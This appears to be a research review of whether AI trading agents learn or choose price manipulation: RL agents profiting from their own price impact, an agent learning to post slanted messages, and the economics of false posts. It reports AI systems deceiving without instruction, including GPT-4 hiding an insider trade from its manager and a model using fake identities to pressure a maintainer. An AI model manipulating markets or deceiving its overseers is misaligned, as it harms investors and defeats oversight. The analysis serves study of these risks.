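All 20 test runs made a profit. The average return was 37.7% over 2,000 trading days (about eight years), or roughly 4% a year, and the best was 51%. Buying and holding lost 33.4% in the same market because the price always drifted back to its starting level. Simple rules for following or opposing recent price moves lost between 0.6% and 3.9%.

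The researchers then removed features of the market one at a time, without retraining the agent.

| Feature removed | Average return | Average number of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 9 |
| Effect of wash trading on the price | 39.7% | 7.7 |
| 10% limit on daily price moves | 37.6% | 8.7 |
| Weaker herding while the agent sells | 37.1% | 8.8 |

None of these features was essential. Neither was the bonus for completing cycles in the original training, which was a more serious worry because it might have caused the pattern. When Zhou and colleagues trained an agent on its final return alone, it still produced 6 to 11 cycles and made more money. A simpler network with 162 parameters also learned the cycle and earned about 50%.

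The followers mattered very little. Their combined demand was less than a hundredth of what the agent could trade in a day. When the researchers reduced the market to a pair of equations, the price swung by 2.17% without herding and 2.27% with it. Agents trained among stronger herders did not reliably earn more. The return was 35.7% with the weakest herding tested, 57.2% at the next level and 40.8% with the strongest. Most of the profit probably came from the impact formula, although the paper presents its agent as a predator living off a herd.

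The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that square-root impact is necessary for such cycles. This claim also comes from the equations, in which self-sustaining cycles disappear when impact is linear. The paper is not entirely consistent here, since it describes a market of herding investors with linear impact as unstable in one place and unconditionally stable in another. Trained agents also made money when they had slightly too little capital to sustain a cycle, so the absence of regular cycles would not show that an agent had stopped profiting from its own price impact.

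*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether an agent can find such a strategy from a realistic amount of data. The paper's market has no trend-following investors. The agent trades over 21 steps and must start and finish with no shares, so it can't profit by betting on the asset's future. It sees only its own holdings, the price and the current step number. After 500 practice rounds of reinforcement learning, it had learned to buy for the first 20 steps and sell on the last.

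The main comparison was with a more traditional method, which is given the correct form of the impact formula, estimates its parameters from past orders, and calculates the best strategy. The table gives the average profit over 1,000 test rounds, in units of 0.0001. An asterisk marks profits that could easily have been luck.

| Method | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
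| RL, 500 practice rounds | 11* | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Calculated with the true formula | 48* | 25* | 23 |

With equal amounts of data, RL was much better in every column. The traditional method's estimates from 500 orders were very noisy. At medium volatility, it estimated the exponent in the impact formula (0.5 under the square-root rule, 1 under linear impact) as 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. The RL agent did not need to estimate the formula, and at medium volatility it beat a method with ten times as much data.

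But only the highest of the three volatility levels comes from a real share, Microsoft in April 2018, and at that level the agent's profit was indistinguishable from zero. The other two levels are less than a fifth as high. The impact curve was also unusually favourable, since quadrupling an order raised its price impact by only about 15%, whereas the square-root rule would have doubled it.

The reward also casts doubt on how much the agent discovered. At each step it adds the value of shares bought, although a true measure of cash would subtract it, so the agent had a direct incentive to buy. Tsaknaki and colleagues link the buy-first pattern to this choice, and when they reversed the sign, the agent sold first. The agent also had to finish with no shares, so the reward and this requirement together determined much of the strategy in advance. The agent did profit in the simulated tests,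 but those profits are weaker evidence of independent discovery than the paper's title suggests.

Tsaknaki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in which an evolutionary program in an artificial market learned by itself to push the price up, let trend-following traders carry it further, and sell to them. In other early work, by Enrique Martínez-Miranda and others, the agent was given a set of actions that included manipulative ones and only had to learn when they were profitable.

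### Whether simulated manipulation would work in a real market

Goldstein thinks results like these carry over to real markets unusually well. People may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, but this is less of a worry with AI agents, "as they do not know the difference between the two".

This is a good answer to one objection, because a Q-learning table responds to the same inputs in the same way wherever it runs. (An LLM agent might infer from its instructions that it is in a test.) But a real market would not supply the same inputs, and the same table can still fail there if investors don't react as the simulated ones did.

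The followers are the obvious place to look for such a difference, since in the simulations they obey a fixed rule that the researchers wrote. Trend followers certainly exist outside the simulations. Kortian cites a survey in which at least 90% of London currency dealers gave some weight to patterns in past prices. In the mid-1980s, the typical currency forecaster thought the dollar was overpriced but still advised clients to buy it for the short term. AI agents may now be following trends too. The agents that Barton and colleagues studied favoured assets from a list of the day's biggest gainers, and Wang and Saxena instructed theirs to follow trends.

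Real followers might learn from their losses and stop, which simulated ones can't do. Kortian gives some reasons to doubt that this would end the practice. New investors keep arriving, and people who have lost their money may save up and come back with the same habits.

It is less certain that trend-following investors would be as predictable as the strategy requires. They would have to trade before others push the price back. Adding one trading date to the De Long model reversed its result, and real followers vary in their timing far more than that. The best evidence of large, predictable waves of buying is still Barber and colleagues' study of Robinhood customers, in which prices later fell only for small companies. If the strategy works anywhere, it is probably in small stocks and minor cryptocurrencies.

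Another objection is that the learners are too simple. Dou and colleagues deliberately chose naive algorithms for their work on collusion, and trading firms can afford far better ones. Better learners might discover manipulation sooner, but they might also recognise a rival's attempt and trade against it, so it is unclear whether they would make manipulation more or less likely.

Dou and colleagues show that price triggers can sustain collusion only when there are not too many informed traders. The collusion that comes from shared bad habits depends on everyone using similarly naive algorithms, and a single trader with a better one could profit by breaking it. Large markets have many competing firms, which is a reason to expect less collusion there. Retail agents are less diverse, since many of them run on the same few models. The accounts that Barton and colleagues saw rush into one token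 were herding rather than colluding, but agents this similar might also fall into the same pattern of pushing prices without planning to.

An agent would also need somewhere to practice. The simulated agents trained for hundreds or thousands of rounds, but a real market can't be rerun, and mistakes there lose money. Firms would therefore train their agents largely in simulators. In a simulator that replays past prices, the agent's orders don't affect prices, so it can't learn to move them. A simulator with a formula for how orders move prices does allow this learning, but the agent may learn strategies that exploit errors in the formula and wouldn't work in a real market.

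The Bank of England went further in 2025, warning that models could learn to profit from market stress and then act in ways that make stress more likely. The bad-news version of the De Long model shows how an agent could do this by selling short, setting off sales by followers, and buying back after the fall. The danger is plausible, but researchers have barely tested it, and none of the experiments above shows an agent learning to cause a crisis. The AI traders in Gufler and colleagues' simulations worsened a temporary fall only by failing to buy, and nothing suggests that they had learned to aim for a fall.

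Goldstein points out that researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms, so market data can't currently settle the question. A lack of large profits wouldn't be reassuring either. An agent that learned to push prices in a faulty simulator might try this with real money and lose, but the investors who followed it would still have bought at an inflated price.

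## Trading agents that learn to post on social media

A trading agent that can also post on social media can try to change what other investors believe before it trades. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tests whether an agent would learn to do this with no goal except profit. Byrd reports that it did and that its profit rose by half, but the paper's tables support a weaker conclusion.

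### How the experiment worked

On a simulated exchange, Byrd replayed every order that Nasdaq had received for eight large companies and one index fund on five days. Two programs traded alongside these orders. Their trades could move the price for a while, but the replayed orders stayed the same whatever the programs did.

One program, the follower, traded based on social media posts. Byrd built it an offline feed to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud, and filled the feed with more than 500,000 posts that a language model had written from the real orders. About once a minute, the follower took a random sample of recent posts. A separate model labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence from 0 to 1. The follower added up the confidences for each label and traded in the direction of the largest total.

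Suppose the sample contains three positive posts with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and two negative posts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. The positive confidences add up to 2.0 and the negative ones to 1.7, so the follower buys. If the sample had included one more negative post with a confidence of 0.7, the negative total would have been 2.4 and the follower would have sold.

The other program, the trader, learned by reinforcement. About every 30 seconds it took in its holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book, and produced two numbers: how many shares to buy or sell, and a tone from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). It could hold or sell short at most 1,000 shares. The software put the tone into words and passed it, with a list of recent orders, to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. Llama then wrote a post in the voice of a stock analyst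 with that view, and the post went into the follower's feed.

The trader's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action, regardless of what the posts said or whether they were true. Byrd stresses that the trader had no other guidance and "did not know what its actions meant".

The learning method, called TD3, is a relative of the Q-learning described earlier, but it works with continuous numbers instead of a table. One neural network picks the action, and two others estimate how much that action will earn. After each step, the method moves both estimates towards

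y = r + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is 0.99, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two estimates of what the next action will earn. If r is 0.2 and the estimates are 1.0 and 1.4, the target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.19. Using the lower estimate makes the program less likely to overrate an action that worked once by luck. The trade and the post's tone form a single action, so the method credits both when a profit follows.

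### How profit could teach an agent what to post

Suppose the trader holds 1,000 Tellwick shares. If a hopeful post persuades the follower to buy and the price rises by 2 cents, the trader's holding gains $20. If a gloomy post persuades the follower to sell, the holding loses $20. Because the trader can observe its own holdings, it could learn to post hopefully when it owns shares and gloomily when it is short. It would then be promoting shares it is about to sell, without having any representation of a lie or a victim.

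Prices also move for other reasons, which makes the effect of the posts harder to detect. If those moves typically change the value of the holding by $100 between decisions, the trader needs about 50 posts of each tone to clearly distinguish the $40 difference between them from chance. If the follower moves the price by only a tenth as much, the trader needs about 5,000 posts of each tone.

Byrd's trader practised on the same hour of trading five times, making a decision every 30 seconds, or about 600 in all. It traded shares of companies like Apple and Nvidia, which are among the most heavily traded in the world, so a single follower would probably have barely moved their prices. Learning would have been much easier with a small stock.

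### Results with and without posting

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the trader shared a market with the follower but could not post, and another 180 in which it could. Each condition had 20 trials per stock. The table gives the average profit per trial.

| Stock | Trader, no posts | Trader, posts | Follower, no posts | Follower, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $570 | $893 | −$15 | −$14 |
| AMD | $437 | $1,200 | −$43 | −$50 |
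| Amazon | $773 | $1,086 | −$20 | −$78 |
| Alphabet | $742 | $299 | −$57 | −$67 |
| Intel | $95 | $117 | −$17 | −$20 |
| Nvidia | $751 | $1,273 | $3 | $19 |
| Palantir | $33 | −$15 | −$44 | −$36 |
| S&P 500 fund | $568 | $1,032 | −$64 | −$42 |
| Tesla | $826 | $1,344 | $101 | $109 |
| Average | $533 | $803 | −$17 | −$20 |

The trader's average profit rose by about 50%, with increases in seven of the nine stocks, and the follower's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to set the tone of its posts so that the follower would trade in a direction that helped the trader.

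### Whether the difference could be luck

Byrd reports no significance test, but the published standard deviations are enough for a rough one. They are large. Apple's average of $570, for example, comes from trials with a standard deviation of about $1,800. The standard error of the $270 difference, meaning the typical size of the error that chance would introduce, is

SE = (1/9) × √[ Σ(a² + b²) / 20 ]

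where a and b are the standard deviations of a stock's results without and with posts, and Σ adds up the nine stocks. The sum comes to about 63 million, which makes the standard error about $197.

The difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If posting had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in six. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about $116 to a gain of about $657. No single stock's difference reaches 1.5 standard errors. Seven increases out of nine is not strong evidence either, since nine tosses of a fair coin produce seven or more heads about 9% of the time. These stocks also tend to rise and fall together, so they are not nine independent tests.

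This calculation treats the 180 trials in each condition as independent and unpaired, which is not quite right, because the data cover only five days and many trials replayed the same stock on the same day. Comparing the two conditions day by day would remove the differences between good and bad days and might make the evidence look stronger, but the published averages don't allow that comparison. Even a clear result would mainly concern those five days and would be little evidence of how posting would work in other markets.

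The spread of the results is another reason for caution. In the average stock, the worst quarter of trials lost at least $783 without posts and at least $45 with them. The best quarter earned at least $2,025 without posts and $2,124 with them. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer bad trials. Posts might have rescued those trials, but a luckier set of training runs would look the same. (The 1,000-share limit also left less room for improvement at the top.)

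### Whether the posts caused the extra profit

Even if the increase is real, it may not have come from misleading the follower, whose average loss grew by only $2.45 per trial while the trader gained $270. That $2.45 is less than a fifth of its standard error, and in five of the nine stocks the follower did better when the trader could post. Sharing a market with the trader seems to have hurt the follower far more than the posts did. The follower made about $11 on average when it traded without the trader, and lost about $17 when the trader was present but did not post.

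The small loss doesn't rule out manipulation, because the follower's orders could have moved the price enough to help the trader without costing the follower much. But Byrd does not report how prices moved after the trader's posts. Byrd also doesn't compare the tone of the posts with the trader's holdings, which would be the most direct evidence. An agent that had learned to pump and dump should post optimistically when it holds shares and is about to sell, not all the time regardless of its holdings.

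The experiment compares a trader that controls its tone with one that cannot post, but it also lacks a useful comparison group in which the software picks the tone at random. Random posts would add noise to the follower's feed and change its orders too, and a program that reads the order book might profit from those changes without learning what to say.

All the results on posting are also in-sample: Byrd tested the trader on the same hour it had trained on. With no follower present, the trader made an average of $518 in that hour but only $20 in a later half-hour of the same day, and it lost money in five of the nine stocks. (The paper's text gives the first figure as $533, which is the average from the runs with a silent trader and a follower.) Most of the profit evidently came from having seen the hour before. This inflates profits in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference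 between them on its own. But the experiment doesn't show whether the trader's posting habits would work in an hour it had not seen.

The follower was also easy to fool, because it trusted the trader's posts as much as everyone else's and could not learn that some of them had cost it money. A follower that could learn might ignore the feed or stop trading altogether, since this one lost money on average in both conditions. Byrd suggests replacing it with a learning agent to find out how much manipulation it takes before readers stop paying attention to a feed.

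Real investors are somewhere in between. They can become suspicious, but in a study by Kakhbod and colleagues, bad advisers still had more followers than skilled ones.

### Byrd's follow-up

Byrd returned to the subject in *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025), a paper for an AI-in-finance conference in Singapore in November 2025. A news item on Byrd's page at Bowdoin College describes the paper's topic as "inadvertently learning to pump-and-dump the stock market with reinforcement learning". *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites Byrd's work for the finding that an RL trader can use a language model to influence the parties it trades with.

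The follow-up therefore revisits the same question but is not an independent check. According to Byrd's research summary for Bowdoin College, this line of work uses two simulators that Byrd created. Even if the two papers agree, their result could depend on how one researcher models markets and followers. An independent check would require someone else to repeat the work with a different simulator, ideally with small stocks and a group whose posts have a random tone.

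Byrd is also interested in prevention. The first paper proposes training such agents to respect norms about when they post and what they say, much as Byrd had earlier tried to stop a trading agent from learning to spoof (place orders it means to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand). More simply, developers can build a trader with no tone output and no access to a social media account, so that it can't learn to use either.

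### Learning it, obeying and choosing it

Discussions of this risk often conflate three claims. The first is that a program can learn to post misleading messages because doing so earns more reward. The second is that an LLM will post them when told to. The third, and most worrying, is that an LLM with an ordinary goal, such as making money, will choose to post them unasked.

Byrd's claim that a trading agent can learn from reward to move prices by posting is hard to dispute in principle, because a post that moves a price can earn reward. Tsaknaki and colleagues make a similar point about manipulation through trades alone, which they say a learning agent finds only where the market already makes it profitable. To learn to manipulate by posting, the agent needs followers who react quickly and trade enough to move the price, and enough practice to notice the effect. How often these conditions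 hold is unknown. Byrd's market may well have fallen short on all of them, so the results only weakly support a claim that is probably true in some markets.

Byrd also arranged much of the scheme in advance, giving the trader a tone control connected to a feed and supplying a follower that relied on the feed. The agent only had to learn to use the control profitably, which is a smaller discovery than inventing the idea of a false rumour. The danger is still realistic, since a company might connect a trading program to its social media account for innocent reasons.

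### When someone tells an LLM to do it

In Byrd's experiment, Llama received some orders and a sentiment and wrote the posts that the prompt asked for, but it also made up details. One post claimed that traders had sold 10,000 shares within minutes, which had not happened. Another announced a large bet on a falling price while predicting a rise. The trading agent had chosen only the sentiment, so the false details came from Llama, which gained nothing from the trade.

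Other simulations have LLMs run the whole scheme. Li and colleagues assigned ten agents roles such as promoter and large investor on a virtual exchange, and *WolfSociety* (2026) includes a pump-and-dump strategist that decides how heavily to promote and whether to sell that day. Such studies can show how a scheme unfolds once an agent has been told to run it. They can't show that a model would produce one without being told to, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not test this.

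Newer models sometimes refuse to help manipulate markets. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to design a pattern of misleading orders that would evade the surveillance rules in a simulated market. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers never reworded the request, so the result is closer to one firm refusal repeated 240 times than to 240 separate tests. They also tested only misleading orders, not social media posts.

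A refusal of this kind depends on whether the prompt reveals the purpose of the request. Sonnet was given the full aim, while Llama was given only a request for an enthusiastic post about a share, which many honest people might make, with no information about what the trader held. A more careful model in Llama's place might have declined to invent facts, but it would have had little reason to refuse to write enthusiastically. A well-behaved writing model may therefore not offer much protection when a separate program chooses the message.

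### Whether an LLM chooses it unasked

The best-known early evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Jérémy Scheurer and co-authors had GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm that was under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about a coming merger and bought the shares, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade in its report to its manager, though nobody had instructed it to break the rule or conceal anything.

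GPT-4 is now several generations old. Its deception also differed from a pump and dump, because it misled its own manager after the trade rather than other investors before it. The result is still relevant because the goal of performing well was enough to lead the model to lie without being told to.

Newer trading tests look somewhat more reassuring. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading jobs in 1,680 simulated sessions of 12 minutes each. The models had to either buy a fixed quantity of an asset cheaply or keep offering to buy and sell it. In some sessions the price responded to displayed orders, so misleading orders could have paid off. The surveillance rules raised alerts only for self-matches, in which an account trades with itself.

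Sonnet's trades with itself look like wash trading in the records, but they were probably careless. With no controls on its orders, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions of two-sided trading, and in only 2 of 30 when the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. A model trading with itself deliberately might also have responded to the reminder, so the drop doesn't show whether the trades were intentional.

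These sessions put the models under much less pressure than the 2023 study did, since nobody told them that a firm was in trouble or that they had to make a profit. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have led to more elaborate plans, good or bad. The alerts covered only a few known patterns. The models could not post anything, so the study provides no direct evidence about false rumours.

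Evidence from outside finance is less comforting. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put LLM agents in a simulated online marketplace where buyers relied on sellers' reputations. The sellers had no instructions to exploit weaknesses in the reputation system, but the test detected manipulation in 43.4% of cases (±14 points) for one weakness, the early period before buyers' feedback catches up. The sellers mostly ignored weaknesses that offered little gain.

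Like crowd sentiment, a seller's reputation is a belief that other people act on and that a dishonest participant can distort. However, the test measured the sellers' intentions by probing their reasoning and did not count buyers who lost money. Reputation on a shopping site also lasts from one sale to the next, whereas someone promoting an obscure token may need to be believed only once.

Models can also deceive people outside simulated markets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which a model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer, although nobody had told it to deceive.

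It is therefore reasonable to believe that some LLM agents will deceive people without being asked when deception helps with a task. None of these experiments tested whether agents will post false claims about shares they own. The closest ones either assigned the role, did not include posting, or studied another kind of deception.

The boundary between learning and choosing could also become less clear. Byrd kept the trader separate from Llama, and only the trader learned from profits. If developers trained an LLM on trading profits and gave it an account, the same model would hold the shares, write the posts and receive the reward. Unlike Byrd's trader, it would start with information about what a rumour is and how people respond to one. Training against deception might restrain it, but training on profits would reward profitable deception.

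A direct test would give an LLM agent some shares, a simulated social media account and a profit target, and let it decide whether to post. Researchers could repeat the test with the same news, once with the agent holding a short position and once with no position. If its claims about the company changed with its holdings, it would be distorting them for profit. The runs with no position matter because a model that writes excited posts about shares it doesn't own may only have learned the style of people who do own them.

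## Producing false crowd sentiment with synthetic content

A false post about a share earns nothing until investors see it, believe it and buy. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, has made such posts almost free to produce, but it helps much less with reaching and persuading investors. Most of the evidence on how false posts affect prices still comes from posts written by people.

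### From a false post to a higher price

Suppose someone who owns shares in a company called Tellwick wants investors to believe that a large manufacturer has ordered its parts. An LLM can write a hundred versions of the story in minutes, and they may be persuasive. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which LLMs were more persuasive than people. But the LLM can't make the order real, and anyone can ask the manufacturer about it. A denial may end the story within an hour.

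One stranger's enthusiasm is easy to ignore, so the story also has to seem to come from many people. Invented personas are now easy to create, and a manipulator needs the fewest when the company is obscure. If Tellwick gets 400 posts a day and its sentiment signal is at the usual 0.1, another 320 hopeful posts would raise the signal to 0.5. If it gets only 20 posts a day, 16 more are enough. New personas still lack a reputation, because they have no record of being right. Some sites also check who is writing. Seeking Alpha, a site for investment articles, allows pseudonyms but requires authors to disclose their identity to the site, and its editors review every article.

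Social networks' ranking systems then determine how many people see the story. They favour posts that get reactions, so accounts that repost one another can make a post look popular. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises a warning from the legal scholar Tom Lin that anyone with a laptop or phone can use AI bots to do this for free. Reaching real investors is harder than that suggests, because a post seen only by other bots doesn't lead anyone to buy shares. The same article cites a reported 1,000% rise in deepfake misconduct between 2022 and 2023. Such counts are only a starting point for investigation, because they measure how many fakes were noticed rather than how many investors acted on them.

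Readers who see the story need a reason to trade on it. Believing a rumour can be reasonable. According to the business school HEC Paris, a surprisingly large share of takeover rumours come true, so an investor who ignored them all would miss some real news. The story also doesn't have to convince every buyer. Once the first believers have moved the price, positive-feedback investors, who buy as prices rise, may follow, and a trading app's list of the day's biggest movers can bring in people who never saw the post.

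AI helps least with selling. The owner's sales push the price down, and accurate information may come out before the owner has finished selling. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a study of 125,475 articles from sites like Seeking Alpha, in which fake articles were more common in the days before a company's quarterly results, when uncertainty is highest. The fake articles lost their influence once the company had reported, so anyone relying on one had a few days at most to sell.

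### What a lie has to earn

A small model shows which of these steps matter most. Let A be the number of readers, b the share of them who believe the story, and n the number of shares each believer buys. Together they buy

D = A × b × n

shares. If each share they buy raises the price by λ, the total rise is λD. The owner holds H shares and loses λH on each of them to the price impact of their own buying and selling. With probability q, regulators catch the owner, who then forfeits the gain and pays a penalty F. The expected profit is

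(1 − q) × H × λ(D − H) − qF

Suppose 20,000 people read the story, each believer buys 50 shares, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by 5 cents. The owner holds 5,000 shares and would pay a $20,000 penalty if detected. The first row of the table assumes that 2% of readers believe the story and that the chance of detection is 10%. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| | Price rise | Gain if undetected | Expected profit |
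|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.00 | $3,750 | $1,375 |
| Only 1% believe | $0.50 | $1,250 | −$875 |
| 20% chance of detection | $1.00 | $3,750 | −$1,000 |
| Large company, one-fiftieth of the price impact | $0.02 | $75 | −$1,933 |

These figures leave out the cost of writing the posts. If a person would charge $500 and an LLM does it for $5, the owner saves $495, while losing half the believers costs $2,250. Cheap writing therefore helps much less than being believed does, and it can't make the scheme profitable in a large company's shares. Selling after half the rise has gone also costs $2,250, which lowers the result in the first row to that in the second.

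If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection, someone who repeats the scheme ten times has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. The model holds b fixed, which favors the liar, because readers may remember who misled them.

### Why readers may go on believing

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, explained how a dishonest adviser can stay credible with readers who remember past tips. An adviser's private information is imperfect, so even an honest adviser is sometimes wrong. Readers therefore can't tell whether a wrong tip was a lie or an honest mistake.

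Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser's information is right 80% of the time. An honest adviser always passes it on, while a dishonest one reverses it a quarter of the time to trade against the people who follow the tip. The dishonest adviser's tips are then right 65% of the time. Each right tip multiplies the odds that the adviser is honest by 0.80/0.65, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.20/0.35.

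A reader whose trust in the adviser starts at 50% ends up at 52% after three right tips and one wrong one. After 20 tips, 13 of them right, the reader's trust is down to 23%, but the adviser can rebuild it by being honest for a while. Benabou and Laroque concluded that where honesty is hard to check, protecting the information in prices may require limits on trading by insiders.

An AI persona with no private information is in a much weaker position because its tips are right only about half the time. After ten right tips and ten wrong ones, the same reader's trust would be about 1%. An LLM can make the persona sound well informed and replace it once it loses credibility, but it can't make the tips come true. If readers understood how easy personas had become to create, they would trust unfamiliar names less, which would also hurt honest newcomers. And many real readers, like the followers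 of bad advisers on StockTwits, don't seem to track whether tips turn out to be right.

Spreading a rumour can be profitable even when it is true. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models an investor who has accurate information but too little money to profit fully from it. Suppose Tellwick shares trade at $10 and are equally likely to be worth any amount between $8 and $12. The investor learns that they are worth $10.30, buys some, and then spreads a rumour that says only that the news is good. The possible values above $10 average $11, so followers bid the price up to $11. Only the investor knows that this is 70 cents too high, and can now sell and go short.

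The vagueness of the rumour makes the second trade possible. The followers also gain on average, because the rumours contain information. People trading for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, lose money.

*On the Profitability of Rumors* (Gelsomini, 2024) added a second group of people, who spread good and bad rumours at random. Followers can't tell the two sources apart, so they discount everything they hear. If half of the good rumours about Tellwick are noise, the price rises only to $10.50, which is 20 cents too high. If trading costs 25 cents a share, the second trade is no longer profitable. Gelsomini suggests that unfiltered internet chatter may already be having this effect.

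Making false content easier to produce may not make manipulation more successful. If AI floods investors' forums with worthless rumours, each rumour, true or false, should move prices less. This assumes that investors know roughly how much of what they read is noise. If they underestimate it, early manipulators could profit until investors catch on.

### How far false articles have moved prices

The best-documented examples of false content are articles that stock promoters paid for. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) examines 171 of these articles, written by 20 authors about 47 companies. A whistleblower had gone undercover to expose the scheme, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it. The sample is small but unusually reliable, because the articles were known to be fake.

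In the three days after a fake article appeared, trading in the share rose over 50% more than after a genuine one. Readers also clicked on the fakes more often. Among the smallest companies, prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, but over the course of a year they fell to 2.5% below where they had started. Kogan and colleagues found no price effect for large companies.

The 8% rise is close to the 10% in the first row of the model, but it took months, which would tie up the owner's money and leave more time for the truth to come out. The 8% figure may also overstate the effect of a typical fake. The SEC is more likely to pursue promotions that worked, and small companies tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings around the same time as the articles, so the articles probably didn't cause the whole rise.

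The researchers also ran language-analysis software on about 350,000 articles from Seeking Alpha and a rival site, Motley Fool. It marked just under 3% as probably fake, and the price pattern for these was similar but much weaker. The software could not confidently classify most articles, so that percentage is a poor estimate of how common fakes were.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which uses the SEC's April 2017 crackdown on stock promotion, also finds that fake articles attracted more attention than genuine ones, but it reaches a different conclusion about prices. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018), prices reacted no differently to the fakes than to matched genuine articles, over either short or long periods. The companies in the fake articles were worth $41.3 million on average, which is tiny for a listed company.

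Advisor Perspectives took this to mean that the market had discounted the fakes, but it could also mean that investors believed them. If readers can't tell fake articles from real ones, prices should at first react to both in the same way. The study's other results fit this reading, since commenters showed no sign of spotting the fakes and Seeking Alpha's editors were only slightly better. The long-run result is harder to reconcile with the reversal that Kogan and colleagues found. However, they found it only in the smallest companies, and with so few known fakes, a handful of unusual stocks could have skewed either study's results.

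The clearest damage may have been to honest writers. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) found that after the SEC made the fraud public, articles on these sites were followed by 23.5% less trading in small companies' shares. The drop included trading on legitimate articles. In the earlier 2019 version, the researchers found no similar fall for articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, which suggests that readers had come to distrust the sites rather than financial news in general. Gelsomini's model would predict this when followers learn that more of what they read is noise.

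### Bots that attach small stocks to famous ones

Promoters automated the amplification of tweets about shares before they could automate writing them. *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) examines about 9 million tweets about US shares, collected from May to September 2017. Twitter users tag a share with a "cashtag", a dollar sign followed by its ticker symbol, such as $AAPL for Apple, and anyone following that cashtag sees the tweet. The paper reports bursts of tweets that mentioned a few famous companies alongside many obscure ones in unrelated industries, most of which traded over the counter, outside the main exchanges.

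The bursts consisted largely of retweets. Retweets made up 76% of the tweets collected about over-the-counter shares, compared with 23% across all markets. Cresci and colleagues then examined the 25,957 accounts behind the 100 largest bursts. Their detection software, which looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar behaviour, classified 71% as bots. Twitter later suspended 37% of the accounts, and the software had classified nearly all of those as bots.

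Bot detectors make mistakes, so the suspensions are useful support for the 71% figure, which would otherwise rest on a single method. The figure applies only to the largest bursts, not to Twitter's investors in general. More importantly, the study did not measure prices, so it is unclear whether the bots' posts drew in buyers over the five months or reached only other bots.

These bots mostly copied text. An LLM could give each account its own wording, making the accounts look less alike and the crowd more convincing. But varied wording would not make a famous company's followers more interested in an obscure share.

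### What happened after AI-written posts

Hirshleifer and colleagues conducted the largest study so far of AI-written investment content. They compared 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles with 64,848 messages from WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets and jokes, all posted between December 2022 and December 2024. They used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to estimate the probability that AI wrote each text. In their own test on investment writing, GPTZero was right 98% of the time.

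The study is about whether articles were written with AI, not whether they were false, and the AI articles on Seeking Alpha seem to have been useful. Authors were 22% more likely to use AI when writing about a company they hadn't covered in the past six months, which suggests they used it for research. Commenters disagreed with one another less after AI articles. When an AI article was one standard deviation more optimistic than usual, the stock returned 35 basis points more over the next week than after an equally optimistic human article, and the difference did not reverse the following week.

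Part of the difference arises because optimism in the human-written articles predicted returns about 15 basis points lower, so optimism in the AI articles predicted returns only roughly 20 basis points higher. That is too little to be worth trading on in most small stocks. Still, it is the opposite of what widespread false promotion would produce, which is a price rise followed by a fall.

On WallStreetBets, by contrast, AI posts became more common after heavy buying by small investors, and the tone of comments followed that of AI posts two to three times as closely as that of human posts. Trading volume and volatility were higher over the next five trading days. The odds of an extreme price jump rose by 44%, but the AI posts' optimism did not predict returns.

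It is uncertain whether AI posts caused the price jumps, because the buying often came first. The posts and the jumps could both be results of excitement that had already started. Hirshleifer and colleagues found no such link between human posts and extreme jumps, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But the people who turn to AI may just be the most excited, and the study can't rule that out.

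The contrast between the sites suggests that editors and readers matter more than who or what wrote the text. Seeking Alpha has editors and pays authors for original analysis. WallStreetBets publishes posts immediately, although its rules ban pump-and-dump schemes and penny stocks. Because it bans penny stocks, the forum is unlikely to feature the shares that are easiest to manipulate, so the study probably reveals little about promotion of the smallest companies.

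The detector also needs more than 50 words, and over 90% of the WallStreetBets messages originally collected were shorter than that. The study therefore leaves out the short, excited comments that would make up most of a false crowd. Its data end in 2024, so they cover much weaker models than those in use now.

### AI personas that campaign together

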